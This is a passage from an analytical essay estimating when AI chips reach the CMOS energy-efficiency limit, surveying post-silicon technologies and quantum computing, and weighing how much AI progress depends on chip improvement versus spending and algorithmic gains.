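| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per four-bit operation | No direct estimate | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Wire length per transistor | About 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | About 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Switching and wiring each use about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ joules per operation at the middle of their ranges (on a logarithmic scale). Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the full ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean of these efficiencies was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule.

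To compare this with the H100, they converted it to sixteen-bit arithmetic. The size of the simplest multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by $4^2 = 16$ and got $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per joule. The H100 performs about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

The result has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. One standard deviation below the central estimate leaves a 41-fold improvement, and one above leaves about 1,000-fold. The next table converts these factors into years from the H100's launch in 2022, using three growth rates. The middle column uses the doubling time of 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs, and the last uses only the gain from TSMC's next transistors.

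| Remaining improvement | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years | At 13% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-fold | 11 years | 14 years | 31 years |
| 207-fold | 16 years | 21 years | 45 years |
| 1,000-fold | 21 years | 27 years | 58 years |

At the current rate, chips would reach the limit around 2038 by the central estimate, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2033 to 2043. Converting between number formats adds to the uncertainty. If energy use grows in proportion to the number of bits instead of its square, the remaining improvement is about 840-fold and the limit moves to around 2042.

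Engineers may also fall far short of the limit. At the midpoints of the ranges, the energy needed to charge each wire falls about 130-fold from its present level, because voltage, capacitance and wire length all drop sharply. The 2022 industry roadmap projected much less progress over fifteen years, with no fall in capacitance per metre, a voltage of 0.6 volts, and the small reduction in gate spacing described above. If wires shorten in proportion to that spacing, these changes reduce the energy by only a factor of 1.7. Wire capacitance per metre had already stayed almost constant from 2007 to 2022.

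The limit on efficiency also limits how far costs can fall. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At present, a better chip at the same price lowers costs much more than cheaper power does. Even if chips became free, their electricity would still cost $3,000, so the cost of a calculation could fall only 11-fold without better efficiency. With free chips and the full 207-fold efficiency gain, it could fall about 2,300-fold.

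Whether that is enough for a singularity depends on which version of the singularity is meant. If each calculation is a four-bit operation, chips at the CMOS limit would need only about 2 watts to perform $10^{16}$ calculations per second, Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's capacity. They would need 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, to perform the $10^{26}$ calculations per second that he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2049, so CMOS can't deliver that forecast. Kurzweil expected a successor to replace CMOS long before then, and the estimate of the CMOS limit doesn't cover chips that compute with light or electron spin, or designs that recover energy instead of turning it into heat.

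### Dettmers and Fu on the end of GPU gains

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks most of the useful gains are already gone. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and had since gained only features that engineers could add once. Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at the company Together AI, answered that month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that AI developers use today's chips very inefficiently. The two debated each other in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*

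Dettmers's date is wrong if taken literally. Performance per dollar rose 3.6-fold between the A100 of 2020 and the GB300, and 2.4-fold even without the GB300's extra four-bit speed. His list of one-off features also fits the date poorly, because it starts with 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, all of which Nvidia had introduced by 2017.

His explanation holds up better than his date. Growth was much faster before 2020 than afterward, and part of the later gains came from eight-bit and four-bit arithmetic, which are among the later features on his list. Dettmers, who specializes in low-precision arithmetic, argues that going below four bits would make either memory use or computation more efficient only by making the other less efficient. He could be wrong, but four bits can be halved at most twice. He also claims that linear progress in any field requires exponentially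 growing resources. If so, chipmakers would have to spend ever more on research to find improvements of the same size.

Dettmers's other main argument is that smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for calculations much more than the energy needed to move data across a chip or between chips. Figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him. A sixteen-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules, while fetching a single bit from external memory uses about 5,000. Fetching a sixteen-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Unless a program uses each number hundreds of times after fetching it, most of the energy goes into moving data.

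Memory also limited how many accelerators companies could make in 2025. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the assembly of chips and memory into one unit, had constrained production more than the supply of processor silicon. The shortage was in factory capacity, which companies can expand, so it doesn't show that memory technology has reached a limit.

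By Fu's figures, leading training runs use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and inference (running a trained model for users) often uses less than 10 percent. Running the chips at peak speed would make training about five times faster without new hardware, roughly the gain from four years of growth at 49 percent a year.

However, better software can't recover all of the unused speed. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each word and does little arithmetic with each parameter, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle during the data movement that Dettmers describes. Serving many users together helps because the chip can apply each parameter to all their requests at once, but every conversation also needs its own data in memory.

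Evidence from 2026 favours Fu's view of how much performance was still available. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long series of actions, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Software may have caused some of the increase, and newer chips with faster or larger memories the rest. If memory was the main cause, hardware was still improving in a way that peak arithmetic speeds don't show, which also counts against Dettmers.

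New chips also continued to get faster. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which manufactures TPUs with Google, shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. A larger share were newer models, which made the average TPU about 21 percent more powerful. These figures don't include prices, so they don't show whether buyers got more computing power per dollar.

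The unused speed Fu described is limited, though. If the 1.8-fold annual gain came entirely from better use of chips and continued at the same pace, training at 20 percent of peak speed would reach the maximum in less than three years, and inference at 5 percent would reach it in about five. Dettmers expected improvements to whole racks of connected chips to run out even sooner, in 2026 or 2027. Fu also pointed out that existing models were trained on older hardware, so the benefits of the newest chips had yet to appear. That delay could keep AI improving for a while after chip improvement slows.

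## What could replace silicon logic, and how ready is it?

In 2002, Kurzweil said that silicon's successor, the sixth paradigm of computing, would be "three-dimensional molecular computing" (The Kurzweil Library, *Internet Insight*, 2002). He meant circuits built in many layers instead of one, with molecule-sized switches. Manufacturers now sell chips with many layers, but they still make the switches from silicon.

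### What became of the sixth paradigm

Kurzweil's favourite material was the carbon nanotube, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. In his 2001 essay, he estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuits would have a million times the computing power of a human brain. On Edge, around 2002, he expected computing to become three-dimensional within ten or fifteen years, before Moore's law ran out. Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube circuit was due on the market the following year.

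*Beyond silicon*, the introduction to a set of surveys from about 2007, reported that researchers had made single logic gates and memory cells from nanotubes but had not yet combined the gates into even an adder for numbers of several bits. Optical computing had reached a half adder, which adds two single bits. DNA computers took 100 to 1,000 seconds for each elementary step. It still predicted that many of these technologies would become significant within 5 to 15 years, so by about 2022, but none has taken a large market from silicon.

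Stacking, however, arrived roughly when Kurzweil expected. Samsung began selling flash memory with 24 layers of cells in 2013, and by the end of 2024 SK Hynix was producing chips with 321. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI accelerators, consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical wires. Since 2022 AMD has sold processors with an extra memory chip bonded on top.

I would not count stacking logic chips as a new computing paradigm, because the transistors are the same. Stacking saves energy only by shortening the wires, a much more limited improvement than a better switch would bring. An H100 already gives off almost 0.9 watts of heat per square millimetre, and eight such layers would give off eight times as much through the same surface. Memory is easier to stack because it runs cooler.

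Stacking doesn't necessarily make logic cheaper either. Flash makers deposit many layers and then etch holes through all of them at once, so an extra layer costs little. Each layer of logic transistors needs its own patterning, so a second layer costs almost as much as a second chip. Even in flash, the number of layers doubled only about every three years between 2013 and 2024.

Kurzweil listed three-dimensional silicon chips among the candidates in 2001, so he can fairly claim a success. This supports his forecast that computing would keep growing by another means, but it is very weak evidence that a new device will be ready when silicon's limits make one necessary.

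The closest thing to the chip he described was made in a Minnesota factory in 2025. Engineers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT designed it with the chipmaker SkyWater. Most stacked chips are assembled from separate pieces, with relatively few connections between them. The team instead built each layer directly on the one below, at no more than 415°C to avoid damaging the finished circuits. The bottom layer is ordinary silicon CMOS. Above it are nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which stores each bit as a high or low electrical resistance.

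In measurements reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), the chip read its memory four times as fast and did four times as much computing as a flat chip with the same area and latency, made from silicon transistors and resistive memory.

The new chip's fourfold gain is over a flat chip of an older generation, so it is still far behind current chips. SkyWater used 90- and 130-nanometre processes, which were state of the art in the early 2000s. A Pentium 4 from 2004, made in a 90-nanometre process, had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, while an H100 has 98 million.

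Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) also mentions larger gains that the team hasn't measured. In simulations, taller versions of the chip ran AI workloads up to twelve times as fast. The researchers see a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in the energy-delay product, which is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. A 1,000-fold improvement could mean, for example, that a task uses about 1/32 of the energy and runs about 32 times as fast.

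Progress has also been slow. IEEE Spectrum's *First 3D Nanotube and RRAM ICs Come Out of Foundry* reports that at a 2019 conference, Max Shulaker of MIT showed the first such wafer from a commercial factory. Researchers needed six more years to show a clear advantage over a flat chip.

### New switches for the same logic

**Carbon nanotubes** replace the silicon channel that carries a transistor's current. When engineers shorten a silicon channel, the gate loses control over it and current leaks through. A nanotube is so thin that the gate can control all of it. But every known way of growing nanotubes produces some that conduct like metals and never switch off. Nanotubes also clump together on the wafer, which ruins transistors and contaminates the factory's equipment.

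Shulaker's group worked around these problems well enough to build a 16-bit processor in 2019, with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors and the ability to run standard instructions, according to Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists claim carbon nanotube transistor breakthrough* describes a nanotube chip that Peking University built five years later for the matrix multiplications used in AI. It has only 3,000 transistors. The chips had different purposes, but they show no sign of the exponential growth that a successor to silicon would need.

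Carbon nanotube transistors still have flaws. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Boosting carbon nanotube transistors through γ-ray irradiation* that nanotubes can surpass silicon's fundamental performance limits, but that defects where the tubes meet the insulator cause leakage and weaken the gate's control.

Radio could give nanotubes a market in the meantime. Electronics For You's *Radio-frequency transistors break 100 GHz barrier* reports that researchers at Peking University and Stanford made nanotube transistors with a cut-off frequency of 152 GHz, the frequency above which they no longer amplify current. But a radio needs few transistors, so radio makers would have little reason to pay for the hardest step, making billions of nearly identical ones.

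**Two-dimensional materials** are crystals only a few atoms thick, so they give the gate the same advantage. The most popular, molybdenum disulfide, has three layers of atoms. A team led by Fudan University in Shanghai used it to build a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors (*RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs*, Semiconductor Today, 2025). The previous record for such a processor was 115 transistors, set in Vienna in 2017.

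In a test that added two numbers, the Fudan team's chip ran at 1 kHz and used 0.43 milliwatts. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, ran 750 times faster. The Fudan chip handles one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers takes at least 32 clock cycles and about 14 microjoules. That is about 20 million times the energy an H100 uses for a sixteen-bit operation. The comparison is harsh because the team wanted a simple chip for small sensors and used transistors with channels 3,000 nanometres long.

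Manufacturing defects are a more serious problem. On the Fudan team's wafers, 99.92 percent of transistors worked. If faults were independent, about 40 percent of the 1,152-transistor registers would have worked ($0.9992^{1152} \approx 0.40$), but only 7 percent did. The team partly blamed its cleanroom, which is less clean than an industrial one. For half of all billion-transistor chips with no spare parts to work, fewer than one transistor in a billion can be defective, and the Fudan defect rate was about a million times higher than that.

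The Fudan chip also has only n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current. CMOS needs p-type transistors as well, and these have been harder to make from two-dimensional materials. Penn State's *World's first 2D, non-silicon computer developed* describes a 2025 computer that has both types, although it can do only simple operations.

The most important result came in June 2026, when the Belgian research centre imec made both types of transistor on one 300-millimetre wafer, the size that leading chip factories use. It worked with TSMC and the lithography-machine maker ASML. According to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026), the pitch between neighbouring transistors was 50 nanometres, close to the 48 nanometres of 3-nanometre silicon. Depositing metal contacts onto such a thin film usually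 damages it, so the partners made the contacts first and laid the film on top.

Ninety-four percent of these transistors worked, which is impressive for a new process but far too low for a processor. A circuit of 100 such transistors would have a 0.2 percent chance of containing no faults. According to Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer*, manufacturers still need a way to transfer the films cleanly at production speed, contacts with lower resistance, better control over how the material conducts, and evidence that the transistors last.

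Other groups are working on the same problems. CNews' *В России появилась технология производства транзисторов в чипах без кремния* (2026) reports that the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology protected the film with a layer of titanium dioxide a few atoms thick. One of its researchers hoped the material could improve energy efficiency by hundreds of times, but that figure was not measured on a working chip. The article also reports that a Chinese company, Shanghai Atomic Technology, opened a demonstration line for the Fudan processor in January.

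**Superconducting circuits** lose almost no energy in their wires, because superconductors have no resistance to steady currents. Their switches are Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors. A voltage pulse through a junction represents a 1, and no pulse represents a 0. One pulse uses roughly $2 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, about 500 times less than today's most efficient transistors.

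Most superconducting designs, however, have to run at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several hundred, so cooling uses up nearly all the energy saved on each switch. Switching the junctions more gradually reduces the energy much further, and in 2020 a team at Yokohama National University demonstrated a four-bit processor that works this way, with more than 20,000 junctions. But junctions are far larger than modern transistors, and nobody has a dense memory that works well in the cold. AI would need such memory more than most other applications.

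All three devices may also hit limits not far beyond silicon's. Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, wrote that nanotubes and superconducting circuits have theoretical limits only slightly better than those of CMOS. Nanotubes and two-dimensional materials could help engineers get close to the 200-fold improvement that seems physically possible, but they wouldn't raise that limit by much, because a computer made from them would still have to charge the wires between its switches. Charging those wires takes about half the energy used at the CMOS limit.

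### Other ways to do AI arithmetic

Another approach is to use physical processes to do a neural network's calculations, rather than imitate the operations of a digital computer. Most of that work is multiplying a grid of stored numbers by a list of inputs, which several physical systems do naturally.

An **analog in-memory** chip stores each number as the conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage $V_i$ to each row makes a current flow through every cell, and the currents in each column add up:

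$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij}V_i$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the conductance of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, and $I_j$ is the answer for column $j$. The chip doesn't have to fetch the stored numbers, which is usually the part of the calculation that uses the most energy, but it must convert the inputs from digital to analog and the answers back. A grid with $N$ rows and columns does $N^2$ multiplications with $2N$ conversions, so larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication.

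IBM demonstrated a chip with 35 million such cells in 2023 and used it for speech recognition. By IBM's measurements, it performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about nine times as many as an H100 does at sixteen-bit precision. But the analog operations are much less precise, because the cells are noisy and their conductance drifts. A model with a trillion parameters would also fill more than 28,000 of these chips, even with one cell per parameter, whereas a conventional chip can reuse the same multipliers for every part of a model.

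**Optical** chips encode numbers in the brightness or phase of light and multiply them as the light passes through adjustable components. The light travels quickly and produces little heat, but the chips have to convert data from electrical signals to light and back. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard models for recognizing images and understanding text. By the company's figures, it performed 65.5 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100, so the conversions and control circuits used at least as much energy as the light saved. Optical components have to be about as large as the wavelength of the light, roughly a micrometre, so they can't shrink as transistors did.

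**Neuromorphic** chips imitate neurons, which send a pulse only when their input passes a threshold. A circuit that receives no pulses uses very little energy. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, simulates 1.15 billion neurons by the company's count. The chips are ordinary CMOS, so the main obstacle is training rather than production. Developers train today's large models with methods designed for dense matrix arithmetic, and they have no equally good way to train pulse-based networks.

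**Thermodynamic** chips compute with the random electrical noise that other designs try to suppress. A physical system that exchanges heat with its surroundings visits each state $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{-U(x)/k_BT}$, where $U$ is its energy. If engineers connect circuits so that $U(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\mathsf T}Ax$ for some matrix $A$, the voltages $x$ fluctuate with covariance $k_BTA^{-1}$. Measuring these fluctuations therefore gives the inverse of $A$, which is laborious to calculate digitally.

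The American company Normal Computing did this in 2025, but with only eight coupled circuits. The method is also slow to give precise answers, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements. Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many measurements. Another company, Extropic, estimates that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. It based that figure on its own modelling of a small task, not on a finished chip.

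All four designs may offer a single large gain in efficiency and then improve no faster than the silicon around them, a concern Aimone raised about brain-inspired hardware. He thought neural computing could keep improving exponentially as scientists learned more about the brain, but he admitted that nobody had a measure of such progress comparable to operations per second. A one-time tenfold gain equals a little over three doublings. Unless these chips can keep improving, they are more like the GPU, which greatly helped AI, than the transistor.

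### Reversible computing

Reversible computing addresses the energy limit more directly. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy use only for erasing information, so a computer that never erases anything can in theory use less. An ordinary AND gate erases information because its output doesn't always show which inputs produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information for its inputs to be recovered from its outputs.

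The circuit also has to recover its electrical energy. Charging a wire of capacitance $C$ abruptly to voltage $V$ wastes $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2$, however good the wire is. If the voltage rises steadily over a time $t$ through a resistance $R$, and $t$ is much longer than $RC$, the loss is only about

$$\frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

Charging a reversible circuit over a time of $20RC$ wastes a tenth as much energy as charging abruptly. But an ordinary circuit is almost fully charged after about $3RC$, so the reversible one is roughly seven times slower.

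At present prices, using slower reversible chips to save electricity would cost far more than it saves. Seven of them could do the work of one H100 and save $2,700 of its $3,000 electricity bill over five years, but the six extra chips would cost $180,000. Reversible circuits also need more transistors to preserve their inputs and a special power supply that recovers charge efficiently.

The case for reversible chips could improve if chips became much cheaper or heat became the main constraint. Their slow circuits would suit tall stacks of logic, for instance, because they give off less heat per layer. So far engineers have built only small test circuits. Unlike most of the other candidates, reversible chips become attractive only when conventional silicon has nearly stopped improving.

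### Why quantum computers won't replace ordinary ones

Quantum computers can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any known classical method. But each step is very slow, so saving a modest number of steps isn't enough to make them faster overall. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated how large the saving has to be. All three did the research at Microsoft, which is developing quantum computers.

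One study compared a hypothetical quantum computer, much better than any that existed, with a single classical chip designed specially for the task. The quantum computer had 10,000 error-corrected qubits and took ten microseconds per operation, and the classical chip had as many transistors as Nvidia's A100.

| | Specialized classical chip | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-bit multiplications per second | 550 trillion | 10,500 |
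| 32-bit integer multiplications per second | 215 trillion | 830 |
| Data in and out per second | 10,000 gigabits | 1 gigabit |

Suppose a quantum computer has to evaluate some function $N$ times to solve a problem, and a classical computer $N^k$ times. If each evaluation takes $M$ basic operations, and one operation takes $t_q$ on the quantum computer and $t_c$ on the classical one, the quantum computer is faster when

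$$NMt_q < N^kMt_c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N^{k-1} > \frac{t_q}{t_c}$$

Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that many proposed applications use, gives a quadratic speed-up, so $k = 2$. For sixteen-bit multiplication, $t_q/t_c$ is about 50 billion, so $N$ must be at least that large. Even if the function is a single multiplication, the quantum computer needs about two months to do 50 billion of them. If the function takes 1,000 multiplications, the quantum computer is faster only on problems that would take either machine more than about 160 years.

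Hoefler and colleagues set a limit of a million seconds, about twelve days, and worked out how many operations the function could contain.

| Operation | Quadratic speed-up | Cubic speed-up | Quartic speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-bit multiplication | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Simple logical operation | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

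A quadratic speed-up is useless here for almost any realistic function. Hoefler and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say this would remain true even if quantum computers improved by several orders of magnitude. With a quadratic speed-up, the time to the break-even point is proportional to $t_q^2/t_c$, so making the quantum computer 100 times faster shortens it 10,000-fold. The function could then contain about 2,000 sixteen-bit multiplications. But someone with an important enough problem could use 10,000 classical chips instead of one, which would cancel the gain if the work divides well among them. The comparison is much more favorable to quantum computers if the function has to run strictly one step at a time, though Hoefler and colleagues consider that case extremely unrealistic.

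Loading data is another obstacle, and for AI it may be the worse one. A model with a trillion four-bit parameters contains four trillion bits. The classical chip in the comparison reads them in 0.4 seconds, while the quantum computer takes more than an hour. For some large systems of linear equations, a quantum algorithm needs exponentially fewer steps, but this advantage disappears if the computer has to load the whole matrix or output the whole solution.

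Quantum computers help most with problems that involve little data and that quantum algorithms can solve much faster. Simulating molecules and materials is the best example, because a short description of the atoms can lead to an enormous calculation. Factoring large numbers, which would break common forms of encryption, is another. Hoefler and colleagues expected no practical advantage from current quantum algorithms in weather forecasting, searching databases or many proposed methods of training AI.

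Recent work has strengthened the case for quantum computers mainly on such specialized problems. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) cites factoring and the task of finding states that a quantum system reaches as it cools. Quantum computers can find these states efficiently, but classical computers can't unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) predicted credible evidence of a quantum advantage in at least one area by mid-2027.

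Quantum computers are also far from ready. According to the *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), recent demonstrations of an advantage on artificial problems used a few thousand operations, while broad practical use in chemistry, materials science and cryptography would take between a billion and a trillion. The plan also lists optimization, but the usual quadratic speed-ups there would face the objection above.

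Even a perfect quantum computer would need a conventional one beside it. Etiemble expects quantum computers to serve as coprocessors because they would be only slightly better than conventional computers at tasks such as playing chess or proving theorems.

### The strongest candidates

The table lists the most advanced results for each technology. The sizes are not directly comparable, because a memory cell does much less than a processor.

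| Technology | Task | Size | Main missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes | 16-bit processor | More than 14,000 transistors | Uniform tubes with no metallic ones |
| Two-dimensional materials | 32-bit processor at 1 kHz | 5,900 transistors | Clean films and good contacts at production speed |
| Superconducting circuits | Four-bit processor | More than 20,000 junctions | Dense memory that works in the cold |
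| Analog in-memory | Speech recognition | 35 million memory cells | Stable cells and much more capacity |
| Optical | Image and text models | One processor package | Cheaper conversion between light and electronics |
| Neuromorphic | Simulated neurons | 1.15 billion neurons | Competitive training methods |
| Thermodynamic | Inverting a small matrix | 8 coupled circuits | Scale and precision |
| Reversible | Test circuits | Small | Cheaper chips and efficient energy recovery |
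| Quantum | Artificial sampling problems | A few thousand operations | Error correction over a billion operations or more |

Whether any of these could prevent a setback depends on how far behind silicon it starts, how quickly it improves, and how long the two overlap. Analog in-memory chips start closest, since they already use less energy than GPUs for some small tasks, and they can work alongside silicon from the beginning. Their weakness is their rate of improvement, because much of their cost is in silicon converters and control circuits, which would stop improving when silicon does.

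Nanotubes have a good chance of overlapping with silicon too, because manufacturers can add them as an extra layer without giving up the silicon chip underneath. Nanotube transistors in that layer can be useful even if they are worse than the best silicon ones, as long as they are good enough to put memory closer to the processor. But nobody has yet built such a chip in a modern process, and the gain from shorter wires shrinks with each further layer.

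Two-dimensional materials are the most plausible replacement for the silicon channel. They are about 24 doublings behind silicon in energy per operation, judging by the Fudan processor. The record number of transistors in a two-dimensional processor rose from 115 to 5,900 in eight years, doubling about every 17 months. At that rate, a two-dimensional chip would match an H100's transistor count in about 2058.

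That date is probably too pessimistic, because it extrapolates from university laboratories, whereas imec made its transistors on equipment designed to produce billions of them. TSMC is already involved, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shows 300mm fab-compatible integration of 2D transistor contacts and gate stacks* describes Intel's similar work as preparation for the 2030s or 2040s. According to Tom's Hardware, the industry's roadmap has two-dimensional channels arriving as early as 2034, while imec expects them around 2041. They will probably be used first in minor supporting circuits. At their current rate of improvement, AI chips would reach the CMOS limit in about 2038, between those two dates.

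## How far does AI progress depend on better chips?

Better chips have contributed the least of the three main drivers of AI progress. The other two are spending on chips and algorithmic progress, which means methods that give the same performance with less computation. If silicon chips stop improving in the 2030s and no successor is ready, the effect on AI will depend on how fast the other two drivers are growing at the time, and on whether methods can keep improving once computing power stops growing.

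### Three sources of growth

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: 4 to 6). Better chips contributed roughly 1.49-fold a year, judging by the growth in price-performance since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 leaves about 3.4-fold a year for spending on more chips or longer training runs, close to Epoch AI's estimate that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

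These factors multiply, so comparing them fairly means comparing their logarithms. Since $\ln 1.49/\ln 5 \approx 0.25$, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Combining the extreme ends of both intervals gives a range of 17 to 37 percent.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much less computation a newer method needs to reach an old score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several results. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples each year in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Ho's 2026 estimate, which also covers the later stages of training, is tenfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an estimate of 3.5-fold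 a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Prices give another way to measure algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on difficult benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. After removing their effects, the paper estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

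The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than advancing, partly because a follower can train on a stronger model's answers, so the estimate is weak evidence of how fast the best models improve.

The table shows how each source's share of the total depends on the estimate used. The growth rates for spending and chips are those given above, and the shares are rounded.

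| Algorithmic progress per year | Share from spending | Share from better chips | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 3-fold | 45% | 15% | 41% |
| 10-fold | 31% | 10% | 59% |
| 60-fold | 21% | 7% | 72% |

Better chips contribute a fifth of the total at most. But this kind of accounting assumes that the three sources are independent, and they may not be. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use chips. Some methods also help only in large models. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the efficiency of pre-training grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the table would disappear without growth in computing power.

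### What a stall would cost

Suppose the next important step in AI needs 100 times as much training compute as today's models. If spending grows by a factor $s$ each year and price-performance by a factor $p$, it takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(sp)}$$

years to get there. If chips stop improving, $p$ becomes 1. The table compares the two cases at three rates of spending growth.

| Spending growth per year | Chips improve 1.49-fold a year | Chips stop improving | Delay |
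|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold, as in recent training runs | 2.9 years | 3.8 years | 11 months |
| 1.56-fold, as in all AI chip purchases in 2025 | 5.5 years | 10.4 years | 5 years |
| 1.1-fold | 9.3 years | 48 years | 39 years |

A complete stall in chip technology delays AI progress by less than a year while spending is surging. The delay grows to decades when spending rises by 10 percent a year, because better chips would otherwise provide four fifths of the growth in computing power.

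Algorithmic progress would shorten all of these times. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers with 10 percent spending growth would reach the equivalent of 100 times the compute in 2.9 years with improving chips and 3.9 years without, a delay of one year instead of 39. The most important question about a stall is therefore whether algorithms would keep improving that fast with hardly any growth in computing power.

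### When might spending level off?

The leading AI companies are still rapidly increasing their spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

That pace can't last long. If spending kept growing 4-fold a year, Anthropic alone would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, roughly a twelfth of the current output of the US economy. Its revenue would have to grow almost as fast, or investors would have to cover an enormous shortfall.

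Growth in spending on AI chips has already slowed across the industry. By Epoch AI's figures for individual chips, companies bought about $15.5 billion of AI accelerators in the last quarter of 2023, $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Spending therefore grew 2.5-fold in the first year and 1.56-fold in the second. The figures value Google's and Amazon's chips at cost and leave out some smaller makers, but these gaps are too small to explain the slowdown.

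Training compute has also been growing faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for leading training runs. A developer can increase its training compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by using a larger share of the chips or training for longer, but both methods have limits.

Power and construction also set limits. The largest data centres now use almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, the computing power of the largest data centre will have grown about 2.2-fold a year. Training compute could then keep growing 5-fold a year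 only if developers combined several sites or ran them for longer.

Chip quality matters more when power is scarce than when money is. Suppose a training run uses one gigawatt today and a developer wants 100 times as much computation in the same number of days. If chips became 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, the larger run would need 38 gigawatts 2.9 years from now. Without that improvement it would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity generation. If the developer couldn't get more than one gigawatt, better chips would still make the hundredfold increase possible in about 14 years, but it would be impossible if efficiency stopped improving.

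A shortage of chips, such as the memory shortage of 2025, can slow AI, and so can a limit of chip technology. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. New factories can end such shortages within a few years, but they can't improve a transistor that has reached its physical limit. The two problems are easy to confuse in price data. If scarcity doubled the price of accelerators, measured price-performance would halve, which would look like a loss of 1.7 years of progress even though the chips were as good as before. The measure would recover when prices fell.

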